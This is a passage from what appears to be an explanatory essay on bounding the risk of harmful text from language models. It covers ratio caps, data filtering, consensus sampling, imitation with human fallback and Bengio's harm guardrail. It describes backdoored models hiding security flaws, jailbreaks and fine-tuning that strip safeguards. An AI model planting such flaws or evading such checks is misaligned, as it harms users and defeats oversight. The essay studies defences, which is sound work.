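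The gap between the lower and upper bounds is still very wide. In one test of Phi-4, the search gave a lower bound of about 4 × 10⁻³⁴, while the upper bound was 0.264. The upper bound came from plain sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens and matches what 12 harmless replies would give. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, so the limit is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. More replies would lower the upper bound, but only roughly in inverse proportion to their number, as with the rule of three.

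A lower bound on p(U) can prove that a model is unsafe, but the ratio bound needs an upper bound. In principle, subtracting the total probability of the harmless replies in the same tree from 1 would give one. But to show that the risk is below one in a billion, the search would have to cover all but a billionth of the probability, which is infeasible unless the replies are very short.

### From flagged replies to human harm

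These methods estimate how often a judge flags a model's text. Importance sampling can't directly measure the same rate for human text, because nobody can calculate the probability that people would write a given text. A model trained on human writing could stand in for people, but the errors discussed earlier would affect the result.

The methods are more useful if the designer takes the model itself as the base distribution. Suppose the model writes flagged text in an estimated one in 10 million replies to a certain request, based on importance sampling. If that estimate is accurate, a system limited to 10 times the model's probability of writing any given text will write flagged text in at most one in a million replies to that request. Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights, which most outside researchers don't have for the leading commercial systems. They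 also tested only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering.

Estimating whether flagged text would lead to harm is harder. The StrongREJECT judge grades how much a reply would help a malicious user. In one example, a reply that began to outline how forgers make passports scored 0.75 out of 1, enough to count as harmful, although a reader may already have known as much. The tests by Nazeri and colleagues are even cruder. Several count a reply as harmful if it contains any of three listed terms, even in a warning.

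The importance sampling formula is equally valid with the harm function h(x) in place of J(x), and then estimates expected harm instead of the rate of flagged replies. But someone would have to supply h(x) for each sampled reply, and the proposal model would have to favour the replies that do the most harm, not the ones that most obviously break the rules.

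## What would make a human-relative bound stronger?

Under a ratio cap of M, a system may write dangerous text with probability up to M·p(U). Some proposals for a stronger guarantee lower this limit by making dangerous text rarer in the base distribution. Others compare the system with a baseline other than ordinary human writing, such as a group of models, which helps only if that baseline produces catastrophic text less often than people do.

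The cap can cancel even a large improvement in the base distribution. Suppose people write dangerous text one time in a million, and a designer makes it 100 times rarer in the base distribution. Under a cap of 100, the system may still write it one time in a million, which at 4 billion replies a day allows 4,000 dangerous replies a day. To limit this to one reply in a billion under the same cap, the designer would have to make dangerous text 100,000 times rarer.

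### Removing dangerous text from the training data

If the base distribution is a language model, a developer can change it by removing documents before training. O'Brien and colleagues did this with the list of biological terms described earlier. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Their strict filter removed every document the list flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in a short final phase with more specialist text. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase, and the share removed there fell to 4.96 per cent.

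The team tested the models on multiple-choice questions about harmless facts related to biological threats. Guessing is a problem with such tests, since always choosing the longest answer is right 46 per cent of the time. In a harder version, the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of common sense and of subjects other than biology, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

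The missing knowledge was also hard to put back. Someone who has a model's weights can train it further on text of their choice (*fine-tune* it), and a few hundred steps of this usually undo safeguards that developers add after training. The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much training in absolute terms, about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They think collecting suitable text would be harder. The benchmark they used, including its collection of relevant papers, cost more than $200,000 to make.

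Anthropic obtained a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on harmless subjects did not fall significantly. Choosing a classifier was difficult because the one that did best on artificial test documents did not help as a second check on real ones. Adding it slightly raised the score on weapons questions.

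Removing words and phrases from training data can work better than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tried both in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After they removed medical tokens, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole medical documents was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. Both factors grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger. Filtering also didn't make the model harder to control. When trained to refuse medical questions, it refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and was no more likely to refuse other questions.

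Other researchers have tried to go beyond filtering. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternates ordinary training on filtered text with steps that push the model away from predicting medical text. In a billion-parameter model, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens to restore the medical knowledge as after filtering alone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine unwanted knowledge to one part of a model and then delete that part, but the experiments used tiny models and harmless topics such as Spanish.

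None of these numbers measures a reduction in p(U). A 7,000-fold loss of computing power does not make dangerous replies 7,000 times rarer, and a model that can only guess on a test might still occasionally write a working recipe. Even if p(U) fell in proportion to the advantage over guessing, Anthropic's filter would offset a cap of only 1.5.

The effect on p(U) also depends on what the filter misses. In the earlier example of a billion documents, one accurate paper accounted for nearly all the expected harm, and 100,000 copies of a useless weapons manual accounted for almost none. A filter that caught every copy of the manual but missed the paper would cut baseline harm by only about 0.01 per cent. This is a good reason to filter with a broad list of terms, which would probably catch the paper, even though it would also remove ordinary biology.

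Filtering also does little when the request contains the knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models answered well. A chatbot that can search the web could find such passages itself. Another safeguard, *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of dangerous topics, stopped models from using the passages, but no combination of defences worked when a model was both fine-tuned and given a passage. Filtering therefore lowers p(U) much more for someone who asks how to make a weapon than for someone who pastes in a paper and asks for help with it.

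Filtering training data seems to work better for knowledge than for attitudes. Models trained without toxic text have not been reliably safer, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because toxicity, unlike virology, requires no precise facts. The same probably applies to fraud, since a model trained without fraudulent letters would still learn from other text how banks write and what frightens people.

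Where filtering works, it lowers the catastrophic part of the baseline and barely loosens the ratio bound. If a model reproduced a collection exactly after the strict filter had removed 8.42 per cent of it, each remaining document would be about 9 per cent more likely than before, so a cap of 10 relative to the filtered collection would be a cap of about 10.9 relative to the original. Outsiders can seldom tell how much a developer has filtered. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the training data of an open-weight model, but Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

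### Learning from careful people

A designer could choose better writers instead of removing texts. If careful experts write dangerous text one time in 100 million and people in general do so one time in a million, a model of the experts gives the same hundredfold improvement as a good filter.

Careful behaviour may also reveal which outcomes are catastrophic. A program that watches people avoid two things cannot easily tell which is a nuisance and which is a disaster. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, point out that people slow down and take more trouble when a disaster is possible. They tested this in a game on a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one edge. Moves sometimes went astray, but the player could accept a penalty to be more careful. Each extra level of care added the same penalty and halved the chance of a stray move,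 so a player who chose many levels must have feared the fall a great deal.

A standard method that did not use the care signals still greatly underestimated how bad the fall was after 10,000 simulated games. A method that used them learned the severity from 100 simulated games. With only ten games played by one of the researchers, its estimates varied considerably but still captured the severity.

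It is unclear whether this would work for writing. In the game, the program could read the level of care directly, but a finished text rarely shows it. If a chemist leaves out a step because it is dangerous, the text looks the same as if she had forgotten the step or never known it. A developer could record more of the writing process, such as how long a writer hesitated, whether she asked a colleague and what she deleted, but no web archive contains this.

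Careful people also disagree about what deserves care. The bird flu researchers were presumably very careful in the laboratory, but still submitted the details for publication. A model of careful virologists would lower the risk from careless answers, but it might write such a paper more often than a model of the general public would, because the general public couldn't write one.

### Requiring several models to agree

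*Consensus sampling* replaces the single base distribution with several models, some of which may be unsafe. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which ones. Their algorithm makes up to R attempts to produce a reply:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it write a text.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would have written this text.
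3. Take the average of the s smallest of these probabilities and divide it by the average of all k. Output the text with a probability equal to the result.
4. If the text is rejected, start again. After R rejections, give no answer.

Suppose we have three models and s is 2. If all three give a text the same probability, the algorithm always accepts it. Now suppose one model has a hidden flaw and writes a certain text with a probability of 0.3, while the other two give it a probability of one in a million. The algorithm draws this text in about one attempt in ten and accepts it in about one of every 100,000 draws. Each attempt therefore has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing the text, the same as with either of the two sound models.

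This works for every text. The chance of drawing a text is the average of all k probabilities, and multiplying that by the chance of acceptance leaves the average of the s smallest. By the union bound, R attempts raise it at most R-fold. For any given text, the s smallest probabilities cannot have a higher average than those of the s safest models. Adding up over all dangerous texts gives the guarantee that

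probability of dangerous text ≤ R · (average probability for the s safest models)

Like the ratio bound, this bound holds for every possible dangerous set, so nobody has to define danger. It uses R in place of M, and it compares a model to the safest models rather than to people.

The price is abstention. Let Z be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which measures how far the models overlap. The algorithm gives no answer with probability (1 − Z)^R:

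| Overlap Z | No answer, R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.003% | practically never |
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The system can answer most requests only if R is larger than about 1/Z. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless models may overlap very little, because a long reply can be worded in many ways and each model tends to word it differently. If so, the designer would have to accept either a large R or a system that rarely answers.

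Kalai and colleagues consider a multiple tolerable for *misalignment*, where a model pursues goals of its own, because a safe model should almost never do so. One of their examples is a model that hides a security flaw in a program. Such a flaw can be impossible to detect by reading the code. If safe models would plant one in every 10^15 replies, an R of 100 allows one in every 10^13, or about one every seven years at 4 billion replies a day.

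The argument is much weaker for misuse. Suppose each model gives a poison recipe one time in 1,000 when asked, because each learned it from the same web pages. The average for the safest models is then also one in 1,000, and an R of 100 allows the recipe one time in ten. Agreement between models is evidence that a text did not come from a flaw peculiar to one model, but not that the text is harmless, because models trained on the same human writing will agree on the dangerous parts too. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The same jailbreak often works on many models, whereas an attacker using a secret trigger would have to plant it in more than k − s of them.

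Consensus sampling thus lowers the part of the baseline that comes from flaws in individual models, but not the part that comes from the human text they share. It could lower both if the models' developers filtered their training data differently. A dangerous paper that one developer's filter missed might then be absent from the other models' training data, and those models would assign its contents a very low probability. But the models would also overlap less on ordinary biology, so they would abstain more often.

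A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), removes abstention. If every attempt fails, its algorithm outputs one of the rejected texts that came closest to acceptance. In the paper's experiments, this version was safer and more useful when some models were malicious. But the fallback adds a term to the guarantee, (1 − Z)^R · ρ, where ρ is the probability that the fallback text is dangerous. The term shrinks quickly as R grows if the models overlap well. If Z is 0.01 and R is 100, however, the fallback supplies 37 per cent of all replies. With a ρ of one in 1,000, the added term is about 0.0004, which is billions of times larger than the one in 10^13 in the example of the hidden flaw. Abstaining is probably better for a designer who cares about catastrophes.

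### Asking a person when unsure

A learned model of people can write things that people never would, and a pessimistic imitator avoids most of these errors by asking for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* describes such an imitator, which considers many models of the person it imitates and keeps those that still fit the evidence. It gives each text the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to write the reply.

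For instance, suppose two models of how a chemist would respond to a question are still plausible. One assigns 90 per cent to a safe answer and 10 per cent to a refusal. The other assigns 70 per cent to a safe answer, 29 per cent to a refusal and 1 per cent to a poison recipe. The imitator answers safely 70 per cent of the time, refuses 10 per cent of the time and never writes the recipe itself. It asks the chemist the other 20 per cent of the time.

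If one of the plausible models is accurate, the imitator itself never writes a text with a higher probability than the chemist would. When it asks her for help, she writes with her own probabilities, so any text is at most twice as likely as if she had written every reply, even when the imitator knows almost nothing about her. These factors could multiply over a long series of replies, but the paper proves that requests for help quickly become rarer. It also proves an upper limit on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the person had acted throughout.

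An imitator that hands over to people when it is unsure needs a lot of human labour. If a chatbot that sends 4 billion replies a day were unsure about one in 1,000, people would have to write 4 million replies a day. That would take 40,000 people writing 100 replies each, and users would have to wait for them. The imitator also has to track every plausible model of a person, which is far beyond any practical method. And since it only imitates, its answers are no better than the person's.

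Pessimism removes errors that a model adds to the baseline, but it does not change the baseline. If every plausible model assigns a probability of 1 in 100 to people revealing a recipe, the imitator reveals it about that often. The method would lower p(U) only through the choice of whom to imitate. A developer can select, train and supervise 40,000 employees, but cannot do so with everyone who has ever written on the web.

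### Limiting the estimated harm of each reply

These methods all restrict how far a system departs from some other writer. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. This guardrail could block a poison recipe no matter how often people write one.

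Nobody knows the true probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a committee of wise people with different theories of the world, one of whom is right. Even if we don't know which one, we can still be safe by listening to whoever predicts the most harm. The guardrail also weights each theory by how well it has predicted the data so far, and ignores theories that have become too implausible.

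Suppose four theories have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and their estimates of the chance that a reply causes harm are 0.01, 0.1, 2 and 5 per cent. The guardrail ranks the theories from highest weight to lowest and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, it keeps the first three. If the limit is 1 per cent, the guardrail blocks the reply because the highest remaining estimate is 2 per cent, although the weighted average of all four estimates is about 0.3 per cent.

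The main theorem shows that if α is less than δ times the true theory's weight before any data came in, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops the true theory, so its highest estimate is never below the true probability of harm. The theorem doesn't require the data to be independent, which matters because a system's own replies change what it sees next. For independent data, a simpler rule also works eventually, though the result doesn't establish how much data is enough. Under this rule, the guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by its estimate of harm and uses the estimate from the theory with the highest product.

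In realistic cases, α would have to be tiny. If the true theory starts with a weight of one in a million and we want 99 per cent confidence, α must be below one in 100 million. The guardrail then keeps theories with almost no support, and nearly any reply will probably count as dangerous under at least one of them. Bengio and colleagues saw this in a small simulation, in which a player chose among ten slot machines that exploded if they paid out too much. The guardrail prevented most explosions when α was low, but only by rejecting almost every move, and when α was high it let the player take risks and explosions were frequent.

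The bound also assumes that the true theory is on the list. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a draft note on a discussion forum, objects that this is circular. Checking the assumption would require showing that the system's picture of the world is accurate wherever harm is possible, and anyone who could show that would hardly need the guarantee. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and list ways to relax it among the open problems. They also note that if the true theory is missing, the weight shifts to the theories closest to it, provided the data are independent. That helps, but the theory that best predicts ordinary events could still underestimate a rare catastrophe.

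The objection is especially serious for writing, where a true theory would have to predict what readers do. Bengio and colleagues leave collecting data about harm to future work, and there is almost no data about catastrophes caused by text. If two theories differ only about catastrophes, their relative weights will not change as long as no catastrophe happens, so the guardrail's decision will depend on their initial weights.

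The guardrail has one advantage over an ordinary estimate. Many victims of fraud never report it, so a system that learns from reports could come to treat unreported harm as no harm. While reports are accurate, the theory that harm is whatever gets reported makes the same predictions as the theory that harm is what actually happens. During that time, the guardrail will probably keep both theories and act on the higher estimate of harm. It might therefore refuse to write something that would stop victims from reporting.

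### Relative, marginal and absolute limits

A designer could also set an absolute ceiling, such as a one in 10,000 chance per year that a system causes a catastrophe. At 4 billion replies a day, this allows an average probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ per reply. The limit for each reply has to shrink as the number of replies grows. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, 25 actions that each have a 10 per cent chance of disaster together make a disaster about 93 per cent likely.

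The ratio bound is one of two kinds of relative standard. The other is *marginal risk*, the risk with the system minus the risk without it. O'Brien and colleagues reason this way in a footnote about models with a search tool. They expect such models to help an attacker only a little, because the attacker could use the search tool directly.

A system can meet one of the two relative standards and fail the other. A chatbot that imitates people perfectly has a ratio of 1, but its marginal risk could still be large if it writes 2 billion replies a day that nobody would otherwise have written. A system that was 100 times as likely as people to explain a fact found in every textbook would exceed a cap of 10 on the ratio, but its marginal risk would be close to zero.

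The best argument for using marginal risk is that it measures what a decision changes. If a library already offers the same information, withholding the system prevents no harm and loses the system's benefits. An absolute ceiling can increase harm. Suppose people answering medical questions make one fatal error in 10,000 replies, and a system would make one in 20,000. A ceiling of one in a million would rule out the system and leave patients with twice the rate of fatal errors.

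On the other hand, marginal comparisons can let the total risk grow without limit. If each new system may add 10 per cent to the risk that existed before it, the risk after 20 systems is 6.7 times as high, even though each one passed. A human baseline rises in the same way if developers keep re-estimating it from a web that contains more and more machine-written text. Marginal comparisons also treat the existing danger as a given. If human writing already carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction per century, adding a tenth of that may look modest, but it is a further 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone. An absolute ceiling makes the acceptable total explicit, and a regulator can divide it among developers.

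It is hard to prove that a system meets a ceiling. Suppose that people write dangerous text one time in a million and that a training filter cuts this to one in 100 million. A cap of 10 then allows one dangerous reply in 10 million, and a second filter that stops 99 per cent of those leaves one in a billion, or about 1,460 a year at 4 billion replies a day. The ceiling of one in 10,000 a year holds only if fewer than about one in 15 million of these replies leads to a catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that the two filters fail independently, which is doubtful, because if one classifier misses a virology paper, the other probably will too.

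For most harms, an absolute ceiling therefore requires evidence that nobody has. It makes more sense for a short list of catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, where a developer can accept the losses from removing whole subjects from the training data and refusing doubtful requests. The ratio cap can stay in place for everything else, including harms that nobody has thought to list.
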